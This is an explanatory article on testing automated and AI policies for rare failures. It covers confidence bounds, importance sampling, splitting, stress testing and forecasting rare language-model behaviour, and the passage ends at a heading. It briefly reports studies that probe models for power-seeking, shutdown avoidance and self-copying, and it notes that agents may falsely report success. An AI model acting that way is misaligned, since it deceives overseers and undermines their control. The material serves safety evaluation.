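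The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all of its n past projects. An observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of another success at (n + 1) / (n + 2), or 92% after ten out of ten. This estimate requires the new product to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. The earlier evidence must also be separate from the test, so a developer who became confident by watching the policy in a simulator cannot count those same runs again.

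The method is also fragile when a failure occurs. The prior statement allows all of θ to rest on a failure probability of exactly zero. A single failure rules out that value, so in the worst case the confidence drops to zero. To avoid this, the assessor also has to justify the lowest plausible failure probability for such a system.

### Ten runs in the tail

An upper limit on how often a policy fails does not show how severe each failure would be. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging the losses in the worst fraction of runs, but if that fraction is 1%, a test of 1,000 runs provides only ten losses to average.

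For policy B, the true CVaR at 1% is a loss of 8.9 euros, but a test of 1,000 decisions cannot produce an estimate close to that. The estimate is a gain of 1.10 euros if the test contains no large loss and a loss of 99 euros if it contains one.

A confidence bound has to allow for losses that the test missed. By the zero-failure bound, at most a share 3/n of all cases is worse than the largest loss in the test, with 95% confidence. Nothing in the data limits how much worse they are. If the assessor knows that no loss can exceed a maximum M, the cautious assumption is that all of these cases lose M. For a tail fraction α larger than 3/n,

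CVaR ≤ (3 / nα) × M + (1 − 3 / nα) × largest loss in the test

Suppose 1,000 test decisions by policy B each gain 1.10 euros, and the assessor knows that no decision can lose more than 1,000 euros. Cases the test missed could still make up as much as 30% of the worst 1%, so the bound on the average loss in that 1% is 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 1.10, or about 299 euros. If the known maximum loss were a million euros, the same test results would give a bound of about 300,000 euros. For a tail fraction of 0.3% or less, the bound equals the known maximum loss, M.

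This bound is crude because a single maximal loss in the test also raises it to M. Thomas and Learned-Miller published a bound in 2019 that uses the whole ranking of losses, but it applies the same margin of error at every rank, and that margin is large compared with a small tail fraction. At a tail fraction of 1%, their 95% bound equals M until the test has about 15,000 runs.

Bounding an average also requires a known maximum. Dietrich and colleagues build on the empirical Bernstein bound, an inequality for values in a known range. Its margin of error has one part that grows with the variation in the data and another that depends only on the range and the number of runs. For policy B's 1,000 identical gains, the first part is zero, as is the usual margin of error, but the second is 8.6 euros. The test therefore can't rule out a true average loss of 7.5 euros per decision.

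Without a maximum loss or some other assumption about the tail, no number of runs can give a useful bound. For any policy and any test of n runs, there could be a second policy that behaves identically except that, on each run, it has a 1/(100n) probability of losing an extra sum K. About 99% of the time, this loss won't occur during the test, so the assessor would report the same bound for both policies. But the extra loss adds roughly K / (100nα) to the CVaR, and K can be arbitrarily large. Any finite bound would therefore be wrong for some policy almost every time. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that averages have the same problem.

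An assessor can put an upper limit on VaR without knowing the maximum possible loss. The largest loss in 299 runs is a 95% upper confidence limit on VaR at 1%, because the chance that all 299 runs avoid the worst 1% of outcomes is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

Firms can sometimes limit the maximum loss, for example by capping refunds or total holdings. This works only if the system enforces the cap whatever the policy does. Knight Capital's account limit was not enforced this way.

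### Setting a policy's limits from test data

An assessor can also use test data to decide how cautious a policy has to be. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of losses. There must be a maximum possible loss, and the policy must have a setting that the firm can make stricter without increasing the loss in any case.

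Suppose an agent pays refunds up to a cap and passes larger ones to an employee. The loss in each case is the amount the agent wrongly refunds, and the firm will not consider a cap above 1,000 euros. It wants an average loss of at most 2 euros per case and has 999 test cases. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each possible cap, add up the wrong refunds the agent would have paid in the 999 cases.
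2. Add 1,000 euros, as if the next case will be as bad as possible.
3. Divide by 1,000, the number of cases including the next one.
4. Choose the highest cap for which the result is at most 2 euros.

The firm can therefore allow up to 1,000 euros of wrong refunds in the test, about half of what the target alone would permit. The method works because, if all 1,000 cases come from the same source, the next case is equally likely to be any of them.

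The guarantee holds on average over both the draw of the test cases and the next case. If many firms followed the procedure, their average loss would be at most 2 euros, but an unlucky firm could get a cap that loses 10 euros per case for as long as the firm uses it. This explains why the method seems to need less testing than the zero-failure bound. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, it requires only 9,999 clean runs instead of 30,000.

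The procedure can control CVaR if the firm replaces the loss L with t + max(L − t, 0) / α, from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and fixes the threshold t in advance. Because the guarantee averages over test samples, it applies to the pooled CVaR of Besbes and Rieger. Dividing by a small α makes the allowance for the next case much larger. With 999 cases and a tail fraction α of 1%, the firm cannot guarantee a CVaR below 100 euros, even if the agent made no mistakes in the test. At 0.1%, the lowest CVaR it can guarantee is 1,000 euros, which is already the maximum loss per case.

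Quantile risk control, which Snell, Zollo and colleagues also published in 2022, gives a firmer guarantee. The assessor sorts the test losses and calculates an upper limit for the quantile at each rank, set high enough that all the limits hold at once with 95% probability. Together the limits form a staircase that describes the worst loss distribution still compatible with the test, and the assessor can read bounds on VaR, CVaR and similar measures from it. The 95% refers to the random draw of test cases, so if many firms each ran such a test, at most one in 20 would end up with a policy whose tail is worse than its bound. The last step of the staircase is at the maximum loss, for the same reason as before, so the bound for a very small tail fraction is just the maximum loss.

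Neither method guarantees performance on a particular kind of case. An agent can meet its overall target and still do badly with customers who write in Finnish.

More recent work applies such guarantees to language models and controllers. In 2025 Chen, Shen, Deng and Lei adapted conformal methods to limit the tail of harm scores, such as toxicity, in a language model's answers. Dietrich and colleagues tested controllers for a car's cruise system and a quadrotor, and bounded the probability that a run from a given set of starting conditions breaks its specification.

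These methods are harder to use for policies that act over many steps. Decisions within a run affect each other, so a 90-day run counts as one data point, not 90. A stricter setting may also increase the loss in some runs, a case that conformal risk control in its basic form does not cover. For example, a cap on orders prevents a buildup of unsold goods but causes missed sales when demand jumps.

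### When 30,000 runs count for less

All of these calculations assume independent test cases. Suppose an assessor builds 300 traffic scenes and runs each 100 times with different random noise. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the scene, 30,000 clean runs amount to 300 independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%. Rabanser and colleagues gave their agents 26 airline tasks, five times each. A clean record over 130 independent runs would put the upper limit on the violation rate at 2.3%, but if repeats of a task always end the same way, the limit is 11%. Dependence also undermines safety checks by a second agent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Two agents that each miss one error in 1,000 may therefore both miss the same error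 far more often than one time in a million.

The test distribution also has to match real use. If the Christmas rush makes up 2% of an ordering policy's work and the policy fails in one rush run out of 50, its overall failure rate is at least 4 in 10,000. An assessor who simulates only ordinary weeks could see 30,000 clean runs and report an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no known way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

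A test counts only the failures that are detected. If a checker, human or automated, catches 60% of failures and finds none in 30,000 runs, the upper limit is one in 10,000 for the rate of detected failures and about 1.7 in 10,000 for the actual failure rate. If an agent can report success on a task it never finished, the share of failures the checker catches may be unknown.

Finally, the policy in use has to be the one the assessor tested. Pan and colleagues, like ESMA, call for new tests after material changes, so a firm that retrains its policy every six weeks would at best need another 3 million clean runs each time.

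## Can simulation find rare failures faster?

In plain testing, most runs cover situations that the policy handles well. To estimate a failure probability p with a standard error of 10% of p, an assessor needs about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 / p runs. A simulator can reduce the number of runs because the assessor can make dangerous conditions more frequent than they are in reality and then correct the estimate for the difference.

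Suppose policy B loses 1,000 euros whenever a certain market condition arises, which happens in one decision out of 10,000. The assessor simulates 1,000 decisions and gives each a 50% chance of this condition, so about 500 of them end in the large loss. The condition arises 5,000 times as often as in reality, so each loss counts as 1/5,000 of a run. The estimated probability is 500 / 5,000 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The estimated CVaR at a tail fraction of 1% is a loss of 8.9 euros, with a standard error of about 0.3. A plain test of the same length would most likely have given an estimate of a 1.10 euro gain.

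### Importance sampling step by step

This method, called importance sampling, is rarely so easy to apply, because the assessor seldom knows exactly what causes the loss. Often the danger grows gradually as some disturbance gets stronger. Suppose gust strength follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a drone's landing policy fails whenever a gust exceeds 4. The failure probability is then about 3.2 in 100,000, and plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

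The assessor can instead draw the gusts from a bell curve centred on 4:

1. Draw a gust x from the shifted curve and run the policy.
2. If the run fails, give it an importance weight, which is the natural frequency of x divided by the frequency with which the shifted curve produces it. Here the weight is exp(8 − 4x).
3. If the run succeeds, count it as zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs.

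A gust of 4 has a weight of 0.00034, and a gust of 5 a weight of 0.000006. About half the runs fail, and 450 runs are enough for a relative error of 10%. The estimate is correct on average as long as the shifted curve can produce every failure that can occur naturally.

Producing more failures is not always better:

| Centre of the sampling curve | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | 0.003% | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% | 99.997% |
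| Runs for a 10% relative error | 3.2 million | 5,300 | 450 | 3,200 | 1.1 million |

Almost all samples from a curve centred on 8 are failures, but the curve hardly ever produces gusts only slightly above 4, which are the kind involved in most natural failures.

*Policy Validation* derives the ideal sampling distribution, which contains only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. But calculating the weights requires already knowing that probability. For its aircraft warning system, *Policy Validation* therefore approximates the ideal by using a simplified model to calculate which starting heights and climb rates are most likely to end in a collision, and drawing those more often. In 50,000 runs this produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 from plain sampling. The improvement was modest,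 partly because collisions were not very rare in this version of the problem, which began only 20 seconds before the aircraft met.

The same weights can correct records of another policy's past decisions, although an assessor cannot choose what those records contain.

### The cross-entropy method

An assessor who does not know where failures begin can use the cross-entropy method to find a good sampling distribution over several rounds. The method requires a *risk score*, a continuous measure of how close a run came to failure, which is available even when no run failed. For a car, the score could be the smallest distance to another vehicle, and in the drone example it is the size of the gust.

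In each round, the assessor draws runs from the current distribution and keeps the tenth with the worst scores. The centre of the next distribution is the average gust in those runs, after weighting each one to correct for how it was drawn. When more than a tenth of the runs fail, the assessor keeps all the failures instead and fits the distribution one last time. With enough runs per round, the drone example goes as follows:

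| Round | Centre of the sampling curve | Runs kept | Next centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Gusts above 1.28 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 1.76 | Gusts above 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | Gusts above 4 (all failures) | 4.23 |

A new sample centred on 4.23 then needs about 450 runs to reach a 10% relative error. The three earlier rounds take 1,000 runs each, so the total is about 3,450 runs instead of 3.2 million.

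Cross-entropy measures the mismatch between two distributions. The method searches a chosen family of distributions, such as bell curves, for the one that best matches the ideal distribution of failures. Gao and Karniadakis (2025) point out in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* that the basic version wastes information by discarding most runs. An improved version replaces the sharp line between failure and success with a gradual transition, so every run contributes to the fit.

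### Multilevel splitting

Some failures develop over many steps, as when a trading policy's losses build up during a day. For such failures, multilevel splitting copies the simulation runs that come closest to failure, without changing the probability of any disturbance.

Suppose failure means losing 5 million euros in a day. The assessor sets thresholds at losses of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million and simulates a few thousand days. Whenever a run reaches the first threshold, the simulator saves its complete state. The assessor then starts a few thousand new runs from these saved states, each with new random events, and counts how many reach 2 million. This continues up to 5 million. If a tenth of the runs pass each threshold,

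failure probability = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, gives an approximation for the error when M runs start at each level:

(relative error)² ≈ sum over the levels of (1 − pₖ) / (pₖM)

where pₖ is the share that passes level k. With five levels at 0.1, a relative error of 10% requires 4,500 runs per level, or 22,500 partial runs in all. Plain sampling would need 10 million complete ones. The approximation ignores the fact that copies of the same run resemble each other, so the real error is likely to be somewhat larger.

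An assessor may not know in advance which thresholds a tenth of the runs will pass. Adaptive multilevel splitting sets them during the test by repeatedly replacing the runs that stayed furthest from failure with copies of runs that came closer. If each round replaces a tenth of the runs, the estimated probability of failure is multiplied by 0.9 each time and reaches one in 100,000 after about 109 rounds. Gozzo (2025), in *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, used the method to price options that pay a fixed sum if an unlikely price movement occurs, and reported a computational gain of up to 200-fold over plain simulation.

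Splitting works only if the simulator can save its complete state partway through a run and start several new runs from that point. For a language-model agent, that state includes the conversation and every file, account and simulated customer the agent can affect. Something random must also happen after the saved point, or the new runs will all end the same way.

The method also depends on the risk score. Gozzo explains that the estimate is correct on average for any valid score, but a poor score makes it vary widely from one test to the next. A natural score can be misleading, as with the hypothetical fund that sells insurance against falling share prices. If the assessor scores runs by their losses so far, the fund looks safest just before a crash, when it has collected the most premiums, so splitting would discard the runs that are about to fail. A better score would measure how much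 the fund would lose if prices fell.

### Finding failures and measuring their rate

Developers who want to repair a policy may need only examples of failures, not their probability. They can then search for failures by any means, without keeping track of weights.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to failure. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor errors and the movements of pedestrians, while the policy under test reacts as usual. Reinforcement learning can train the search program, which receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each disturbance according to how unlikely it is:

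total reward = failure bonus + sum over the steps of log(probability of the disturbance)

If no failure occurs, a penalty based on how far the run was from failure replaces the bonus and guides the search. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest reward is the most probable. A program that looks for any failure, however improbable, may produce absurd ones, such as a pedestrian who sprints backwards into a car. Koren, Alsaif, Lee and Kochenderfer applied the method to automated vehicles in 2018.

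The probability of the most likely failure path can be much lower than the total probability of failure, because many other paths may also end in failure. Suppose a flight has 100 steps, and each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a gust that causes a crash. The most likely crash path has a single gust at one particular step, and its probability is about 1 in 1,100. But the gust can come at any of the 100 steps, so the probability of a crash is almost 1 in 10.

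The share of search runs that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate either. If half of them end in a crash, the search program may just be good at causing crashes. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the zero-failure bound assumes that the runs come from the test distribution, while the search draws from a different one that changes as it learns. Dietrich and colleagues add that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the conditions that lead to failure.

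A search can still help with the estimate by showing where to centre importance sampling. In the drone example, that is at the most likely failure, a gust of just over 4. In *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) build their sampling distribution around the most likely failure point and the shape of the nearby boundary between safety and failure. They prove limits on the error for problems with many normally distributed disturbances, provided most of the failure probability lies near that one point.

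### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Sometimes the only information about a run is whether it failed, so there is no risk score to guide the sampling. But an agent fails more often early in training than at the end, so Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used failures from earlier versions to learn which situations were dangerous for the final one.

Uesato and colleagues tested agents on two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the second, the agent had to keep a humanoid body with 21 joints standing from a random starting posture, and failed if the body fell. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation and the agent's stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many starting situations, ran the agent in the one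 with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

To estimate the failure probability, they used the predictions for importance sampling, drawing each situation in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its predicted risk. If two situations were equally common but one had four times the predicted risk, they drew it twice as often. The square root is the best choice when chance also affects what happens after the starting situation.

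| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, plain testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |

Guided sampling helped less with estimating the failure probability than with finding a first failure, because an estimate has to account for all the ways the agent can fail. To get within a factor of three of the true probability with 95% confidence, plain sampling needed 11,000 runs for driving and 510,000 for the humanoid. Guided sampling needed 750 and 15,000, so it was about 15 and 34 times as efficient.

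The gain depends on earlier versions failing in ways related to the failures of the final one. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike. For example, training might teach an agent a new strategy with a weakness that no earlier version had. As a safeguard, they suggest running a plain test in parallel and using its result if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

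### Testing automated vehicles

Danger on the road often arises from how several vehicles react to each other over time, so a tester has to control more than the starting situation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to test a vehicle. Most of the surrounding cars behave as they would in real traffic. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Importance weights then correct for the changed probabilities.

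Such a network is hard to train with ordinary reinforcement learning, because nearly all the data come from moments when no crash is possible. "Dense" reinforcement learning removes those moments from the training data. In one experiment this eliminated 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes where ordinary training had failed. That network only had to find crashes, so to measure their rate, Feng and colleagues used a different reward, which is higher for traffic that makes the estimate less variable.

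The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 times |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
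| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car reacted to virtual vehicles around it as if they were there. For the 400-metre highway, Feng and colleagues checked their method by also simulating 234 million tests in natural traffic. The trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic, but after weighting, the overall crash rate and the mix of crash types agreed with those in natural traffic. The same check is impractical on a track because it would take more than 20 million drives.

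*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposed a safety assessment by independent testers that includes this approach, and a two-part version followed in October 2026. The assessment tests basic skills and estimates the crash rate. In *Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues report results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In simulation, it passed 6 of 14 skill tests and had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. The tests also showed that it stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

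Importance sampling is hardly necessary at a crash rate this high, since 33,000 simulated miles in natural traffic would produce about 100 crashes. The reduction in miles matters much more for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, which would need about 33 million miles to produce as many.

### Low estimates with small error bars

The most serious error with these methods is missing a whole group of failures. Suppose the drone also fails in gusts below −3.5, which come from the opposite side and occur in 23 out of 100,000 cases. The true failure probability is then 26 in 100,000. An assessor who knows only about gusts above 4 and centres the sampling there would report 3.2 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10%. This estimate is about one-eighth of the true probability, but the assessor could not tell that from the data.

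In theory the method is still correct on average. The sampling curve would produce a gust below −3.5 about once in 31 trillion runs, and that run would have a weight of at least 3.6 billion. If a sampling distribution cannot produce some failures at all, the estimate is too low even on average, and Wang and colleagues point out that more runs cannot correct it.

Estimates can also be too low even when the sampling reaches all the failures, if a few runs have most of the weight. With 450 runs drawn from a curve centred on 8, nearly every run of the original drone example fails, but a typical estimate is roughly 40 times too low. About 89% of natural failures involve gusts between 4 and 4.5, which this curve produces only once in 5,000 runs. An assessor can detect this problem by checking how much the largest weight contributes to the total, but this check would not reveal a problem in the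 example with two failure regions.

Weights become more uneven in longer runs, because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. The average squared weight is 1 when all weights are equal. If the assessor shifts every disturbance by half a standard deviation, it rises to about 12 after 10 steps and 70 billion after 100. Feng and colleagues limit this by changing one vehicle's behaviour only at a few critical moments, so all other steps have a weight of 1.

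The study also shows how training can lead to a low estimate. In one variant, the network learned from traffic that the network itself was controlling. The resulting test underestimated the vehicle's crash rate, although the increasing frequency of crashes during training had looked like progress.

A common remedy is to draw some runs from the original distribution. If a tenth of the runs are drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10, but a missed region is still hard to find. About 45 of the 450 drone runs would come from the original distribution, and the chance that at least one of them includes a gust below −3.5 is 1%. It would take about 13,000 such runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

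Dietrich and colleagues derive a guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability when the weights are limited. In their test of a car's cruise control, this bound approached the true failure probability faster than the one from plain sampling. However, the guarantee can require many runs when failures are very rare. If half the runs use plain sampling, ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes at least 172,000 runs by their formula, compared with 30,000 runs without a failure when all runs use plain sampling.

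Other remedies try to find the missing regions. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) explain that an adaptive method can concentrate on one group of failures and miss the rest if it uses a single sampling distribution and moves it towards the most promising run in each round. Their method combines rising thresholds with several sampling distributions that adapt at the same time, and reuses the runs from all rounds in the final estimate. It was consistently more accurate than competing methods on their benchmark problems, including some with several separate failure regions.

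Gao and Karniadakis add a heavy-tailed distribution that sends some runs far from the current centre, and gradually reduce its share. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) combines a broad exploratory distribution with several adaptive ones, and penalizes overlap among the adaptive ones so that they spread out.

All of these methods reduce the chance of missing a failure region, but none can prove that the search has found every one. Researchers can check an estimate against the known answer on a benchmark, but an assessor of a new policy does not know how many failure regions there are. All of the methods may miss a region that is small and far from the others.

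### When the simulator is wrong in the tail

Even a perfect estimate describes only the simulated world. Suppose real gusts have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. Gusts above 1 are then only about 15% more common than in the simulator, which is easy to overlook in a short record. But gusts above 4 are more than four times as common, at 14 in 100,000, a discrepancy far larger than a sampling error of 10%.

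The error can also be in how the system responds. *Policy Validation* tests a warning policy designed for aircraft that can accelerate vertically at up to 1 m/s². If the real limit is 0.25 m/s², the policy performs poorly in some situations because the aircraft takes longer to start climbing.

Developers can adjust a simulator to match real accident records, as Liu and colleagues did for traffic in *Part I* (2026). Their simulated drivers occasionally fail to notice a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often such errors occurred until the mix of crash types resembled the real one. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because the researchers had fitted the simulator to crash data, this close match is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it would otherwise be. The comparison also covers only crashes between human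 drivers, who may behave differently around an automated vehicle.

Track tests remove some of the uncertainty because they use the car's real brakes, tyres and computers. The surrounding traffic is still simulated, so a track test would repeat any error in how the simulation models other drivers.

An assessor can use the runs saved by importance sampling to examine such errors. If only the frequency of the disturbances is in doubt, the assessor can reweight the existing runs without making new ones. For example, reweighting the same 450 drone runs for a standard deviation of 1.1 raises the failure probability from 3.2 to about 14 in 100,000. If the doubt is about how the aircraft or other drivers respond, the assessor has to change the simulator and run the tests again, but 50 versions at 450 runs each would take only 22,500 runs.

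## Can the worst cases be forecast from milder ones?

Rare-event simulation works only if the assessor can push a simulator towards failure. Engineers who build flood defences can't do that with a river, so they extrapolate from past water levels. They may have 60 years of records and need to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood. They study how quickly the highest recorded levels become rarer with height, then extend that pattern to higher levels. An assessor can do the same with the losses of an automated policy, provided there is reason to believe that the pattern continues.

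### One family of tails

The branch of statistics behind such forecasts is extreme value theory. Its most useful result here dates from the mid-1970s and concerns losses above a high threshold u. For a wide range of distributions, the excess over u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution, as *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) explains. If x is the size of the excess,

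probability that a loss above u exceeds u + x ≈ (1 + ξx / σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess. The shape ξ (the Greek letter xi) determines how quickly the tail thins out:

- If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum, at u − σ/ξ.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), an exponential tail, in which each additional σ of loss is about 2.7 times as rare.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. The Pareto version of policy B's large losses has a ξ of 0.8. At 1 or more, the average loss is infinite.

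A fit takes four steps:

1. Choose the threshold. If it is too low, the fit includes ordinary losses that don't follow the formula, and if it is too high, few losses remain. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025), for example, uses the highest tenth of the data.
2. Find the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable.
3. Raise the threshold and fit again. According to *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016), the estimates of ξ should agree within their margins of error.
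4. Calculate the loss for the rarity of interest.

The last step gives the *return level*, the loss that a run exceeds with probability p. This is the VaR at a tail fraction of p. If a share s of all runs exceeds the threshold,

return level = u + (σ / ξ) × [ (s / p)^ξ − 1 ]

Suppose 500 of 10,000 simulated runs lose more than 100 euros, and the fit gives σ = 40 and ξ = 0.2. For the loss that one run in a million exceeds, s / p is 0.05 / 0.000001 = 50,000, and 50,000^0.2 is about 8.71. The return level is therefore 100 + 200 × 7.71, or about 1,640 euros. The same fit also gives the average loss beyond that level:

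CVaR = (return level + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ) ≈ 2,080 euros

A small change in ξ moves the forecast a long way. The table keeps σ at 40.

| Shape ξ | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that one run in 1,000 exceeds (euros) | 230 | 260 | 290 | 340 | 400 |
| Loss that one run in a million exceeds (euros) | 360 | 530 | 880 | 1,640 | 3,390 |

With 500 losses above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ) / √500, or 0.05, so any value between 0.1 and 0.3 is plausible. This uncertainty hardly matters when forecasting the one-in-1,000 loss, which is within the range of the test. But for the one-in-a-million loss, the forecast with ξ = 0.3 is almost four times the forecast with ξ = 0.1.

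No value of ξ would help forecast the worst loss under the original policy B. Its ordinary decisions all gain 1.10 euros, so they contain no information about a loss of 1,000. Extrapolation requires the worst losses to arise in the same way as the milder ones.

### Learning from runs that did not fail

Some failures have no natural size, and a test may contain none of them. Suppose two driving policies each completed 1,000 trips without a collision, but the smallest gap to another vehicle was two metres under one policy and five centimetres under the other. The zero-failure bound is the same for both. An assessor can distinguish them with a risk score, such as the smallest gap on each trip, and extrapolate the scores to a gap of zero, which is a collision.

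Language models allow a similar score because their replies are partly random. A query that produces a harmful reply one time in 500 will probably look harmless if the assessor tries it once, but the assessor can estimate the probability by asking many times. For a fixed reply, the assessor can calculate the probability without repeated queries by multiplying the model's probabilities for each successive word.

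The score has to measure how close each case came to the failure in question. For example, extrapolating from the past losses of a fund that sells insurance against falling share prices would give no warning of a crash.

### A line through the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such scores to forecast how risky the riskiest query in a large deployment would be. Their method works as follows:

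1. For each evaluation query, calculate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each is. Among 1,000 queries, the highest is roughly a one-in-1,000 score, the next a two-in-1,000 score, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these shares, plotted against the scores.
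5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the line puts the one-in-1,000 query at a probability of 0.1%, and the score rises by 0.4 each time queries become ten times rarer:

| Rarity of the query | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1.93 | −1.53 | −1.13 | −0.73 |
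| Probability of the behaviour | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 12% |

A straight line means the scores have an exponential tail, so the method in effect sets ξ to zero. The highest of many scores from such a tail approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, so Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. Fixing the shape avoids the instability in the earlier table, but it biases the forecast if the true tail is curved.

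They tested it on requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries per topic. The models were two Claude models from 2024 and their versions from before safety training. In the main test, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores.

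| Method | Evaluation queries | 10,000 in deployment | 50,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel tail | 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| Gumbel tail | 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Bell curve | 100 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| Bell curve | 1,000 | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

With 100 evaluation queries, the line was slightly worse than the bell curve for a deployment of 10,000 but better at every larger size tested, by a wide margin at 90,000. With 1,000 evaluation queries, it was clearly better at every size, though an error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 20. Over all settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, yet 72% of the forecasts were within one. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line was too low 34% of the time and the bell curve 72% of the time, and an underestimate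 gives false reassurance.

The forecasts did better on misaligned choices. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no evaluation instruction made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the bell-curve forecast. A model's answers to these questions may not reflect what it does when it can act freely.

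A harmful reply can also become likely over many queries, even if each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 evaluation queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In the tests of the riskiest query, the deployment was at most 900 times as large as the evaluation, and all queries came from the same source. A real deployment can involve billions of queries, and its users may ask for things that were not in the evaluation.

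### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined when this method fails. They split its error into three parts.

Chance affects every forecast. The highest of 1,000 scores should be one that occurs about once in 1,000 prompts, but in a particular sample it might be one that occurs once in 300 or once in 5,000. Schwarzer and Niekum show that this error has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. With ten scores, it usually makes the forecast too high. In their smallest test, with 44 evaluation and 891 deployment prompts, the average forecast for a perfectly straight tail would be right for a deployment about 2.7 times as large. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

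A straight-line forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line as queries get rarer, and too high if they level off. A generalised Pareto fit can correct for some of this curvature because its shape can vary, but it makes the forecast more uncertain.

The most dangerous error arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. If a share ε of inputs is of that kind, the chance of this happening with M evaluation and N deployment inputs is

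(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If one input in 10,000 is of a rare kind, there is a 90% chance that this kind will be absent from 1,000 evaluation inputs but appear among 100,000 deployment inputs. The line fitted to the evaluation results then describes only the common inputs, and no other way of extrapolating from those results would reveal the missing kind.

An assessor can check for curvature by holding out some of the data. With 10,000 scored runs, for example, the assessor can use 100 to forecast the worst score among the other 9,900, then compare the forecast with the actual worst score. This check cannot detect a kind of input that is missing from all 10,000 runs.

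### Eleven models and real prompts

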